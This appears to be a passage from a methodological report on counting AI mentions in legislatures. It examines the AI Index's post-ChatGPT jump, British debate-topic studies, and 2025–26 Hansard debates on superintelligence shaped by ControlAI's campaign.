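Here $y_t$ is the number of mentions in year $t$, and $D_t$ is 0 up to 2022 and 1 from 2023 onwards. The trend before ChatGPT is $a + bt$, where $b$ is the yearly increase. The jump above that trend in 2023 is $c$, and $d$ is the change in the yearly increase afterwards. The error term $e_t$ is the variation the model doesn't explain. If the model uses the logarithm of $y_t$ instead, the trend before ChatGPT is steady percentage growth rather than a straight line.

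The published series runs from 2016 to 2024, with seven years before the change and two after it. The model has two unknowns for the period after 2022, $c$ and $d$, and only those two data points to estimate them from. It will therefore fit both points perfectly whatever their values, so nobody can judge the model from that fit.

The estimated size of the jump also depends heavily on the trend assumed before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI reported in 2023 that mentions had grown nearly 6.5 times since 2016, which implies about 206 in 2016. The table compares the 2,175 mentions that the 2024 edition reports for 2023 with four simple guesses at the 2023 count without ChatGPT.

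| Assumption about 2023 without ChatGPT | Expected mentions | Extra mentions |
|---|---|---|
| The fall of 2022 repeats (13 percent) | 1,080 | 1,095 |
| No change from 2022 | 1,247 | 928 |
| Average growth of 2016 to 2022 (37 percent a year) | 1,700 | 475 |
| Straight line through 2016 and 2021 | 2,080 | 95 |

The last row treats 2022 as a temporary dip, which probably favours the sceptical view too much, and it uses the 2023 edition's slightly higher figures. Still, it shows that the jump looks so large partly because the year before was unusually low. Attention was already growing quickly in the US, where Stanford HAI found that mentions in the Congressional Record more than tripled between the 2017–18 and 2019–20 Congresses. A proper fit of the model would use the yearly data that Stanford publishes alongside each edition, taken from one edition throughout.

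### The other events of 2023

Suppose that the jump is real and large. ChatGPT is still only one of several things that could have produced it:

- On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
- On 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee and asked for regulation of powerful AI models.
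- On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman and many prominent AI researchers signed it.
- On 1 and 2 November, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

Ordinary legislative business on AI also increased. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, the web summary of the 2024 edition, notes that in 2023 the EU reached a deal on its AI Act and President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Legislators would have had reason to discuss both even if no one had published a letter.

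With yearly data, the model can't tell any of these apart. To see why, replace the single jump with a separate one for ChatGPT ($C$), the pause letter ($L$), Altman's testimony ($T$), the extinction statement ($X$) and the Bletchley summit ($B$). For simplicity, leave out the change in slope:

$$y_t = a + bt + c_1C_t + c_2L_t + c_3T_t + c_4X_t + c_5B_t + e_t$$

Each of the five variables is 0 up to 2022 and 1 from 2023 onwards, so they are identical, and the data determine only the sum $c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4 + c_5$. Attributing the whole jump to ChatGPT fits exactly as well as attributing none of it. Treating 2022 as one twelfth exposed to ChatGPT would technically allow a separate estimate of its effect, but that estimate would depend on December alone, when many parliaments rise for Christmas.

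Monthly counts could show whether mentions rose between December 2022 and February 2023, before the pause letter, and whether they rose again in November. They would still not easily separate the effects of Altman's testimony and the extinction statement, because the two came only two weeks apart and both Congress and the House of Commons usually take a break in late May. The AI Index's other series on Congress, which counts mentions of AI in committee reports, has only one figure every two years. Stanford HAI found 136 mentions in reports from the Congress of 2023–24, up 84 percent from the previous one.

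Comparing countries provides some evidence that the Bletchley summit mattered. The count in Britain, which hosted the summit, rose from 146 in 2022 to 405 in 2023, accounting for more than a quarter of the worldwide increase. But Stanford probably counted Britain in smaller units than Spain at the time, which would exaggerate Britain's share. The American count rose by 74 percent, from 138 to 240, without a summit at home, though Washington had Altman's testimony and the executive order.

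The rival events weren't independent of ChatGPT. The British government would probably not have organised a summit on AI safety in 2023 if chatbots had still been a niche product, and Altman's testimony would have drawn far less interest. If "caused by ChatGPT" means that the count would have been much lower without it, the claim is probably true, and the events that followed from ChatGPT are part of its effect. But the yearly counts don't show whether legislators were reacting to the product itself or to warnings about what might come next. Stanford HAI was more careful in 2026, when it described the growth in hearing witnesses as "consistent with" the arrival of generative AI tools in late 2022.

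### What the series can show about AGI and extinction language

The distinction between ChatGPT and the warnings about AI matters most for AGI and extinction language. A legislator who tries ChatGPT may well give a speech about homework or copyright. The pause letter and the extinction statement were about losing control of AI and about human extinction, so they are more obvious sources of that language. A count of "artificial intelligence" combines both kinds of speech.

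The AI Index count can even move in the opposite direction from AGI and extinction language. The published number of sessions that mention AI rose from 1,557 to 1,889. If the share of those sessions that discuss AGI or extinction had fallen from 2 percent to 1.6 percent (both figures are invented), the number discussing either would have dropped from about 31 to about 30. A relative fall of about 18 percent in the share is enough to cancel out the increase. The share quite likely falls as AI spreads into debates on hospitals, schools and policing, even if worry about extinction is growing too.

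A sitting adds one to the count whether it includes a full day's debate on human extinction or a minister names AI once in a list of growth industries. Once nearly every sitting mentions AI, the count reaches its ceiling and levels off, and many more speeches about superintelligence wouldn't raise it.

The few speeches Stanford has printed give some idea of what the count contains. The 2023 edition quotes five legislators from 2022, chosen to cover different parts of the world. An Australian minister wants to invest in AI manufacturing, a Japanese member worries about data rights and online political advertising, a British MP asks about discrimination by automated systems, and a Zambian minister describes a weather forecasting project. The fifth, a Brazilian, uses the word "extinct", but he is referring to professions that technology will make obsolete. None of the five mentions AGI or loss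 of control.

Five hand-picked quotations can't show what share of the speeches is about catastrophe, and all five date from before the jump, when such talk was presumably rarer. Stanford's yearly counts can't show it either, because Stanford searches for one phrase and publishes only totals, without separating mentions of AGI, superintelligence, extinction or loss of control from the rest. To get separate counts, a researcher would have to search the parliaments' own records for each group of terms, ideally month by month from at least 2021, so that the low count of 2022 isn't the only baseline.

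## How British AI debates changed from 2015 to 2024

Researchers have studied what members of the British Parliament say about AI, as well as how often they mention it. The main study is the University of Helsinki one that found the 2018 peak. Ajda Pretnar Žagar of the University of Ljubljana carried it out for Reimagine ADM, a project on public values and automated decision-making, and explained each step in a blog post. She found that talk about the risks of AI forms a separate group only in recent debates. This is weaker evidence of growing concern than it would otherwise be, because she also changed how she selected speeches, starting from the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

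She and David Moats later compared Britain with Slovenia in a paper in Brodén, Fridlund and colleagues' workshop volume, *Digital Parliamentary Data in Action (DiPaDA 2024)* (2024). Their paper uses mostly the same British material and gives more of the numbers.

### Two ways of selecting speeches

For the period up to 21 July 2022, Pretnar Žagar searched for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in ParlaMint, the multi-country collection that Erjavec, Rupnik and colleagues (2024) describe, and found 1,025 speeches. For 1 December 2022 to 17 April 2024, she collected debates with either term in the title by hand from the Hansard website, which gave 501 speeches from 40 debates. Neither selection covers the four months in between.

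AI rarely came up in British debates in the ParlaMint years. Pretnar Žagar and Moats found that 0.17 percent of British speeches mentioned it, or about one in 600. Interest was still fairly widespread, with 22 percent of speakers bringing AI up at least once. Lord Clement-Jones, the most frequent speaker on AI, gave only 4 percent of the speeches that mentioned it, compared with 19 percent for a single member in Slovenia, so the British count doesn't depend on one member.

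### From sentences to a map of topics

Pretnar Žagar began with a word cloud, which prints the most frequent words in the largest type. It mostly showed parliamentary courtesies such as "noble Lady", so she removed them. The second cloud showed "data", "work" and "technology", and she was surprised that "data" was so prominent.

She then kept only the sentences that mention AI. This removes a lot of irrelevant text, but it can also remove warnings. If a member says "AI is improving fast. It could wipe us out", she would keep only the first sentence. She found the shortened text harder to interpret and repeatedly had to return to the full speeches.

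Next, a program called FastText turned each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so a sentence about cancer screening should end up close to one about hospital scanners even if they share few words. A method called t-SNE then placed the vectors on a flat map, keeping similar ones near each other. Finally, a Gaussian mixture model treated the points as overlapping clouds and assigned each point to the cloud it most likely came from.

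Pretnar Žagar had to choose the number of clusters in advance, and because the points didn't separate neatly, she set it to four. The clusters covered healthcare, data protection, Brexit and industry. From reading the debates, she concluded that much of the discussion was about keeping Britain's industrial advantage in AI.

When she added the later debates, healthcare and data protection remained prominent. A more general EU cluster replaced the Brexit one and merged with defence, and a new cluster on risks appeared, made up mostly of recent sentences. She calls this an encouraging shift in Parliament from using AI as a rhetorical device or discussing it as a handy tool to addressing its dangers.

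The lack of a risk cluster before 2022 is weak evidence that nobody talked about risk. With only four clusters, a few dozen sentences about risk would fall into the cluster on data protection or industry. Extinction is an even rarer subject, so it would probably never get its own cluster, even if several members had spoken about it at length.

### Words near "AI" and words typical of each year

Pretnar Žagar also counted co-occurrences, meaning words that appear within five words of "AI", "artificial" or "intelligence". She drew these as a network, with lines between words that often occur together. The network was hard to read, and when she kept only the 30 best-connected words, they were all connected to each other. It linked "artificial" to "intelligence", which showed that she had built it correctly, but she learned little else from it. For example, she couldn't tell whether members who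 said "data" and "use" wanted data used more or less.

In the version by Pretnar Žagar and Moats, "risk" is among the words most closely associated with AI in Britain, along with "opportunity", "sector" and "public". They removed words that occurred fewer than ten times before drawing the picture. This cutoff is a sensible way to keep the picture readable, but it would exclude "extinction" if members had used the word nine times.

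The most informative step, in Pretnar Žagar's own view, was word enrichment, which finds the words typical of each year. Suppose there are $N$ speeches, $K$ of which contain a certain word, and $n$ of the $N$ are from the year in question. If $k$ of that year's speeches contain the word, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is

$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(K,n)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

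In an invented example, four of ten speeches contain "summit", including all three from 2023. The probability of this happening by chance is 4/120, or about 0.03, so "summit" is typical of 2023 by the usual cutoff of 0.05. The test excludes parliamentary phrases such as "noble Lady" without a special list, because members use them every year.

The table gives the number of British speeches per year and some of the words that Pretnar Žagar and Moats found most typical, with the events that probably explain them.

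| Year | Speeches | Typical words | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4 | carney, currency | Remarks by the Bank of England's governor |
| 2016 | 41 | robotic, revolution | Speculation about the future |
| 2017 | 145 | car, driverless | Self-driving cars |
| 2018 | 280 | industrial, data, health | Industrial policy and the NHS |
| 2019 | 146 | clinician, topol, hospital | A review of technology in healthcare |
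| 2020 | 183 | covid, coronavirus | The pandemic |
| 2021 | 158 | defence, cyber, aukus | A defence pact with Australia and the US |
| 2022 | 80 | clearview, enforcement | A data protection case against a company |
| 2023 | 679 | summit, safety, risk | The AI Safety Summit |
| 2024 | 191 | developer, label, regulator | Proposals for legislation |

No word for extinction, superintelligence or loss of control is in the top five for any year. Speakers may still have used such words, since the test picks out words that distinguish one year from the others and the paper prints only five for each year.

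The paper also seems to contain a counting error. Its yearly figures add up to 1,907, but it gives a total of 1,406 British speeches. The difference of 501 is exactly the number of speeches in the debates that Pretnar Žagar collected by title. The simplest explanation is that many of the later speeches went into the table twice, though the paper doesn't say so. Duplicates make a year's words look more typical than they are. In the invented example, entering the three speeches from 2023 twice lowers the probability from about 0.03 to 0.004. "Summit" and "safety" would probably be typical of 2023 anyway, but the figure of 679 speeches shouldn't be used.

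### The peak of 2018

The selection problem doesn't affect the 2018 peak, because all the speeches from 2015 to 2021 come from one keyword search. Pretnar Žagar attributes the peak to the Lords committee's report on AI and to the AI Sector Deal, a £1 billion agreement that she says built on the report. The typical words partly support this explanation. "Industrial" fits the deal, but it also fits the "fourth industrial revolution" that members often mentioned, and the other typical words suggest that much of the discussion was about the NHS.

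In 2018, 280 speeches mentioned AI, compared with about 145 each in 2017 and 2019. Part of the difference may be because Parliament sat less in 2017 and 2019, which were both general election years. A mention rate for each year would correct for this. It would also help to count how many of the 2018 speeches came from debates on the committee's report, and how many members mentioned AI that year without that prompt.

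### Testing the new cluster on risks

In debates with AI in the title, members have time to discuss what might go wrong, and ministers have to respond. The keyword search also picked up speeches on hospitals or trade that mention AI in only one sentence. One would therefore expect more talk of risk in the later material even if Parliament had not changed.

To see how large this effect could be, let $r_D$ be the share of AI sentences that are about risk in debates devoted to AI, and $r_O$ the share in other debates. If a fraction $d$ of the selected sentences come from the devoted debates, the overall share is

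$$r = d\,r_D + (1-d)\,r_O$$

Suppose that risk makes up 20 percent of sentences in devoted debates ($r_D$) and 2 percent in other debates ($r_O$) throughout the period (both figures are invented). If the keyword search takes a tenth of its sentences from devoted debates, risk makes up 3.8 percent of the sentences it finds. Selecting debates by title makes $d$ equal to 1 and raises the share to 20 percent. Switching from keywords to titles would therefore make talk of risk appear to rise about fivefold, even though what speakers say has not changed.

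A Swedish study in the same volume shows how much the selection rule can affect results with real data. Karlsson, Borgström and Lundahl collected speeches on the marketisation of Swedish schools in two ways. Searching for "independent school" and "free school" gave 2,875 speeches, and choosing debates by their headlines gave 1,374. Only 777 speeches were in both samples, 22 percent of the total. Centre-right members gave 53 percent of the speeches in the keyword sample and 37 percent in the headline sample. The debate grew more intense over time in the keyword sample, but there was no general increase in the headline sample.

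Most topics appeared in both Swedish samples, which is somewhat reassuring for the British study. But about an eighth of the speeches chosen by headline belonged to two clusters, on segregation and school vouchers, that were absent from the keyword sample. A researcher who switched from keywords to headlines partway through would have reported both as new topics.

There are still good reasons to think the British shift is partly real. Parliament very likely talked more about safety in the year of the Bletchley summit. Debates elsewhere changed at about the same time. *When Politicians Talk AI*, a study of debates in the US, the EU, Singapore and Switzerland, found a steep rise after ChatGPT's release, driven mostly by concerns about ethics and regulation. When Pretnar Žagar and Moats had material only up to 2022, the topics they reported for Britain were healthcare and company takeovers,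 such as that of the AI firm DeepMind. Their abstract, published in the workshop programme *Digital Parliamentary Data in Action (DiPaDA 2024)* (DHNB, 2024), doesn't mention risk. However, the size of the change is still unknown.

### What a consistent selection would require

The two rules and the two periods make four possible sets of speeches, and the blog post analyses two of them.

| Selection rule | 2015 to July 2022 | December 2022 to April 2024 |
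|---|---|---|
| Every speech that mentions AI | 1,025 speeches | Not collected |
| Every debate with AI in the title | Not separated | 501 speeches |

A fair comparison has to stay within one row. The bottom row is easier to complete, since it only requires finding the debates before July 2022 that had AI in the title. To complete the top row, the researcher would have to download every contribution from July 2022 onwards, split it into speech turns as ParlaMint does, and run the same keyword search. That would also fill the four-month gap.

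The two rows could show different trends. If the share of talk about risk rose among all speeches that mention AI but stayed flat within the titled debates, members were probably holding more debates about AI rather than saying new things in them. If the share rose only within the titled debates, those who debate AI at length had become more worried, while other members went on mentioning it in passing.

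The researcher should fit one clustering model to both periods and repeat it with, say, 4, 8 and 16 clusters to see whether the risk cluster still appears. A simpler and probably better alternative to clustering would be to have two people read a random sample of sentences from each year and mark the ones about risk.

### Whether any of this isolates existential risk

"Risk" can refer to many different things in these debates. Pretnar Žagar and Moats quote the MP Sarah Olney, who spoke in 2023 about "the risk of AI-generated material flooding the market" and harming creative workers. Her sentence contains both "AI" and "risk", so it helps make "risk" a typical word of the 2023 debates. "Safety" is just as ambiguous. They also quote Lord Vaizey, who in 2024 described the government's focus on safety as making AI "as safe as possible for consumers".

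A House of Lords report on large language models (2024) has separate headings for near-term security risks, catastrophic risk, uncontrollable proliferation, existential risk and societal risk. A single cluster on risks could contain all five, and the published results don't show how much of it, if any, is about human extinction.

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) includes an early count of AI terms in Hansard, but it covers no term for extinction or AGI and stops two years before ChatGPT, so it can't track those topics either. It counted each British remark containing a term once, so a member who spoke three times in a debate could be counted three times. This supports the guess that Britain's total fell sharply in a later edition because Stanford had switched from counting remarks to counting sessions.

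So none of these studies measures existential risk separately, but the British speeches would be a good place to start. Pretnar Žagar and Moats have put their data online, and a researcher could search it for "existential", "extinction", "superintelligence" and the variants that members use. The search should cover the full speeches, because a warning may come in a sentence that doesn't mention "AI". If 2 percent (another invented figure) of the 1,406 speeches discussed extinction, there would be about 28 of them, few enough for one person to read in full and judge each speaker's stance.

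## Superintelligence in Hansard in 2025 and 2026

The British speeches that Pretnar Žagar studied end in April 2024, and "superintelligence" did not stand out in any year. In the winter of 2025–26, members used the word repeatedly in five proceedings within eight weeks, and in September 2026 an MP introduced a bill to ban the technology. A count of the word in Hansard will almost certainly rise sharply during this period. Much of the increase probably comes from a few afternoons and a small group of speakers, several of whom thank the same campaign group for its help.

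### From Westminster Hall to a bill

Iqbal Mohamed's debate on AI safety took place in Westminster Hall on 10 December 2025. According to Hansard (2025), twenty members spoke besides the chair, and most of them talked about harms AI already causes. Sarah Russell said that image generators depict female solicitors as barely clothed. Chris Evans defended novelists whose books AI companies copy, and Mark Sewards explained why he had shut down an AI replica of himself. Only Mohamed, Ben Lake and Victoria Collins used the word "superintelligence", and the minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not use it in his reply. Lake wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence until people can understand and control it. The Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, thought it naive to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI.

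The subject moved to the Lords on 8 January 2026, in Lord Fairfax's debate on MI5's warning. He asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Kidron used "control" in a different sense. She worried about Britain's dependence on American suppliers such as Palantir, and argued that AI will evade control because people have designed systems in which no one is responsible. Her speech fits Chin and colleagues' broad definition of loss of control much better than their narrower ones.

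Lord Hunt of Kings Heath raised superintelligent AI at question time on 26 January and again on 29 January in a debate about an international moratorium. On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked when ministers expected superintelligence to arrive and what it would do to the country.

Related language also appears in written questions. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member asks how the science department defines AI loss of control and whether other departments share the definition. Narayan begins the answer, dated 5 March, by saying that many experts take the possibility seriously. In May, an MP asked about "existential risks" on a par with nuclear or biological threats. In the reply, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the minister turned to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots.

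The most ambitious item is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. It would ban the development of superintelligence, punish offenders with fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a global ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government said the bill was not the right approach, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The Commons is due to debate the bill on 13 November 2026, but it is unlikely to get much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

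Sobel's bill may also change what "superintelligence" means in Hansard. On 29 January, Lord Tarassenko defined it as the top level of a five-level scale from Google DeepMind, at which AI outperforms all humans. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill instead covers any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. A system could meet the bill's definition and still be worse than people at many things. A count of the word through 2026 will therefore combine mentions of two rather different ideas.

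### Counting one debate

The moratorium debate of 29 January (Hansard, 2026) is short enough to count by hand. The figures here and in the next part are this report's own counts from the transcripts. The count for 29 January includes every word that begins with "superintelligen" and any hyphenated forms, though none appear. Hunt's formal question and his speech count as two turns because Hansard prints them separately.

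The word occurs 23 times. It appears in 8 of the 14 speech turns (57 percent), and 7 of the 12 speakers use it. Lord Clement-Jones, who also ranked first among speakers on AI in the earlier British data, uses it most, and Hunt and Baroness Foster tie for second. Lord Clement-Jones and either one of them together account for 10 of the 23 occurrences (43 percent).

The table also counts the abbreviation "ASI" and gives each speaker's position on a moratorium or prohibition. The positions are judgement calls.

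| Speaker | "superintelligen-" | "ASI" | Position on a moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clement-Jones | 6 | 0 | For |
| Hunt | 4 | 2 | For |
| Foster | 4 | 0 | For |
| Tarassenko | 3 | 7 | Thinks it unenforceable |
| Markham | 3 | 0 | Against a one-sided one |
| Bishop of Hereford | 2 | 0 | For |
| Strasburger | 1 | 10 | For |
| Patel | 0 | 5 | Thinks it won't work |
| Stevenson | 0 | 4 | Against suppressing ASI |
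| Neville-Jones | 0 | 0 | Desirable, but not possible soon |
| Blake (whip, on timekeeping) | 0 | 0 | None |
| Lloyd (minister) | 0 | 0 | None stated |
| Total | 23 | 28 | |

Counting the abbreviation "ASI" along with "superintelligence" changes the ranking of speakers a lot. Lord Strasburger gave perhaps the gloomiest speech of the afternoon, covering bioterrorism, nuclear war and the elimination of humanity, and he called a moratorium and binding regulation "our only hope". He comes last among the seven speakers who said "superintelligence", because he used the word once and then announced that he would call it ASI. With both terms counted, he comes first with 11 of 51 occurrences, ahead of Tarassenko with 10. Hunt also announced that he would use the abbreviation, but mostly didn't.

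Matches for the abbreviation "ASI" need manual checking. Baroness Neville-Jones refers to the "ASI Security Institute", presumably meaning the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. The table excludes this false match.

The choice of term also affects which side seems to dominate. Five speakers supported a moratorium and five doubted or opposed one. The supporters account for 17 of the 23 "superintelligen-" words (74 percent), but 29 of the 51 occurrences (57 percent) once "ASI" is included. King and colleagues found the same problem with abortion, where people on different sides choose different words. One debate can't show whether sceptical peers generally prefer the abbreviation, and the difference here may be accidental, but it is large enough that anyone counting mentions of superintelligence should include both forms.

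### Five proceedings together

The same rule gives the following figures for all five proceedings.

| Date | Proceeding | Occurrences | Speakers using the word | Occurrences from ministers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Commons debate, AI safety | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 January 2026 | Lords debate, MI5 warning | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| 26 January 2026 | Lords questions | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 29 January 2026 | Lords debate, moratorium | 23 | 7 | 0 |
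| 3 February 2026 | Lords question | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | 62 | 21 different people | 5 |

One of the December occurrences is "super-intelligence" with a hyphen, and another is part of a book title. The total covers only proceedings about the subject, and members no doubt used the word elsewhere in those months.

Four people (Clement-Jones, Fairfax, Hunt and Foster) account for 26 of the 62 occurrences, and 49 of the 62 fall on three days in January. A monthly chart would therefore show a peak in January and a sharp drop in February, but only because two peers secured debates and one of them also asked a question.

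Clustering also makes these numbers less informative than they look. Suppose that a researcher wants to estimate what share of mentions endorse a ban. Mentions in the same debate tend to resemble each other, because they respond to the same motion and often come from the same person. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of mentions, $m$ is the average number per debate and $\rho$ is how strongly mentions in the same debate resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With 62 mentions in five proceedings, $m$ is 12.4. If $\rho$ were 0.5 (an invented figure), the 62 mentions would carry about as much information as nine independent ones. The formula is approximate here because the debates differ in size.

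Copies of Hansard can attribute words to the wrong speaker. In the website Westminster Brief's export of the 26 January exchange, *Superintelligent AI* (2026), most speakers' names appear above the next speaker's words. As a result, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, appears to ask for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, but Hunt's speech three days later confirms that Baroness Harding made the request. A program that used these labels would credit Lloyd with five uses of the word instead of three. The export also prints the last answer twice and omits the opening question, so the day's count of ten is a minimum. In the figures above, each passage is credited to the next speaker named, which fits what the speakers say about themselves and each other.

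### What speakers do with the word

None of this shows whether a speaker accepts that superintelligence is dangerous. To find out, a coder first has to specify the claim, because a speaker may accept one claim and reject another. In the moratorium debate, Hunt and Lord Markham agreed that superintelligent AI is risky but disagreed on whether anyone could enforce a ban. Markham pointed out that nuclear weapons have spread even though they require huge, visible facilities. He thought superintelligent AI would be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium could let North Korea or al-Qaeda build it first. Hunt had already answered this kind of objection by citing nuclear and chemical weapons treaties from equally difficult times.

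Six passages in the table are coded against the claim that superintelligence, or the AGI that might lead to it, is a real danger in the coming years.

| Speaker | What the speaker says | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfax, 8 January | Superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, and there may be only five years to act | Endorses |
| Bennett, 8 January | There is "a great deal of hype around AGI" | Rejects |
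| St John of Bletso, 26 January | Which risks to jobs come from superintelligence rather than generative AI? | Asks |
| Leong (minister), 3 February | "Some experts believe" AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 | Reports |
| Berger, 3 February | Superintelligent AI "is expected to emerge" in the next couple of years, and nobody knows how to make it safe | Endorses |
| Ranger, 3 February | Most experts expect AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" | Reports, and probably rejects |

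Baroness Bennett and Lord Ranger are the clearest sceptics here, and neither says "superintelligence". Bennett says "AGI", and Ranger says "artificial general intelligence" and "the singularity", so a search for "superintelligen-" would find the believers' speeches but miss those of both sceptics.

Berger's reply shows how a claim can change stance between turns. Lord Leong, the minister, had said that there is considerable debate and that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligent AI "is expected to emerge" within a couple of years. Leong had reported the opinion of some experts, and Berger restated it as an expectation that the government seemed to share. A coder who read only her turn might conclude that the minister had conceded the point.

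Some speakers are hard to code even with the full text. Lord Patel began by saying that he agreed with Hunt about moratoriums, but a few minutes later he said that moratoriums will not work, so two careful coders could easily disagree about him. The table of speakers above uses his later statement because he went on to argue for it, recommending regulation and cooperation with other countries instead of a moratorium.

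Ministers' replies cause a more systematic problem, because a minister answering a question about superintelligence will often repeat the word, whatever the government thinks. In her opening answer on 26 January, Lloyd called superintelligence "the subject of ongoing debate" and said that people disagreed about its definition and whether it is achievable. She used the word again when she explained that the AI Security Institute looks for possible pathways towards it, and a third time when asked about risks to jobs. Her three uses are 30 percent of that day's total, but in none of them did she say that superintelligence is coming or that the government should prevent it. On 8 January, Leong added one mention of AGI and one of superintelligence just by noting that several peers had brought them up.

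Three days after using the word "superintelligence" three times, Lloyd closed the moratorium debate without using it. She talked instead about "advanced AI" and its ability to "evade human control". Her position was much the same on both days, so the change in wording does not show a change in the government's view. Any count should list ministers' turns separately, and a researcher interested in what legislators think should probably leave them out.

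### ControlAI's part in the debates

ControlAI is a non-profit organisation that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. On 8 January, Fairfax said it had helped him prepare his speech, and Baroness Ritchie thanked its policy advisers for their briefings. Hunt and Foster thanked it on 29 January. These four peers account for 21 of the 62 occurrences, about a third. The campaign's reach could be wider, since a member can use a briefing without saying so. Clement-Jones, for example, described ControlAI's proposals in detail without saying whether it had helped with his speech. Mohamed thanked two people from another group, PauseAI, which had sent a briefing to MPs.

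The fullest figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), co-written by lgonza of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI. Between December 2024 and 5 May 2026, ControlAI gathered 125 signatures from politicians for a statement on superintelligence. About three staff members did this work, holding more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign, just under half signed afterwards. Of the signatories, 93 sit at Westminster, split about equally between the two houses. The other 32 belong to devolved legislatures, so their speeches there will not appear in Hansard.

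The evaluation discloses a conflict of interest. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI was able to comment on the draft before publication. The evaluation's data also come from ControlAI's own reports. Outsiders can easily check the number of signatories, because signing is public, but they can't check the number of meetings in the same way.

In the statement's sentence about extinction, the signatories report that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk a global priority. A coder would mark the stance of that sentence as reporting, although lgonza describes the statement as recognising the risk of extinction from AI. The signatories say in their own voice that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they ask for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The 125 signatures are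 therefore good evidence of support for regulation and weaker evidence that 125 politicians expect AI to threaten human survival.

The transcripts also contain signs of shared material. On 8 January, Lord Goldsmith warned against being left "scrambling for retroactive solutions". Three weeks later, Foster said that Britain must not be caught "scrambling with retroactive fixes". In the same speech, she described superintelligence as compromising national security and "upending international stability". ControlAI's page *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence in nearly the same words. The page describes an amendment to a cyber security bill that Sobel, working with ControlAI, proposed in March. The amendment would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Baroness Cass, who spoke about halfway through the debate of 8 January, said that she could drop some of her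 quotations because colleagues had already used them.

A common briefing is the most likely explanation, but Foster was in the room when Goldsmith spoke and may have picked up the phrase from him.

ControlAI's influence is clearest in the September bill, which it drafted. Sobel has also said that he joined the coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for regulation. The bill's title will add hits in Hansard searches, as bill titles do in the Congressional Record.

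### An inflated count or an informed Parliament

One interpretation is that an organised campaign inflates the count. Three or four people book meetings, supply facts and phrases, and help members to secure debates, and the word "superintelligence" then appears in Hansard dozens of times. The rise in mentions may mostly measure how hard one small organisation is working, even though it looks on a graph like a spontaneous rise in concern across Parliament. It could disappear if the organisation ran out of money.

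The other interpretation is that briefings are an ordinary way for legislators to learn, since few peers have time to research every subject they speak on. For the 8 January debate, the House of Lords Library published its own background paper, and Viscount Camrose used its notes to argue that governments need a shared definition of AGI. Two other speakers quoted a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. Companies also lobby, on a much larger scale. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI involving the industry between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one involving ControlAI, although ControlAI's campaign was aimed mainly at backbenchers. On this view, a member who calls for a ban has made a public commitment that opponents can quote for years, regardless of who suggested the wording.

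Both interpretations are partly right. ControlAI very likely affected when members spoke, how often and in what words. It seems to have had less influence on their conclusions, since half of the speakers who took a position in the moratorium debate doubted or opposed the proposal its campaign supports. Some of its allies were interested in AI long before it approached anyone. Fairfax said he first spoke about AI in the Lords in his twenties. Lord Stevenson volunteered that he had consulted no other agency, "alive or automatic", about his speech.

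lgonza concedes that some signatories might have reached similar views without a briefing, but still concludes that ControlAI was clearly the major contributor, because such strong acknowledgement of extinction risk by parliamentarians had happened only in Britain. That argument isn't very convincing. Brad Sherman was warning the US House of Representatives about AI and the fate of the human race before ControlAI began its outreach. Britain also differs from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with ControlAI, such as having hosted the Bletchley summit.

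Two kinds of data would help to settle the matter. The dates of ControlAI's meetings with each member would show how many mentions the briefings produce. A researcher could compare members briefed early with members briefed later, during the months when only the early group had had a meeting:

$$\text{effect} = (A_e - B_e) - (A_l - B_l)$$

$B$ is the share of members who used the word before the early meetings, $A$ is the share who used it afterwards, and the subscripts stand for the early and late groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that the early group goes from 2 to 12 percent and the late group from 3 to 6 percent. The briefings would then account for 7 percentage points of the early group's rise, and news and general interest for the other 3. Members who already care about AI may accept meetings sooner, which would exaggerate the effect. ControlAI could avoid this by sending its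 invitations in random order.

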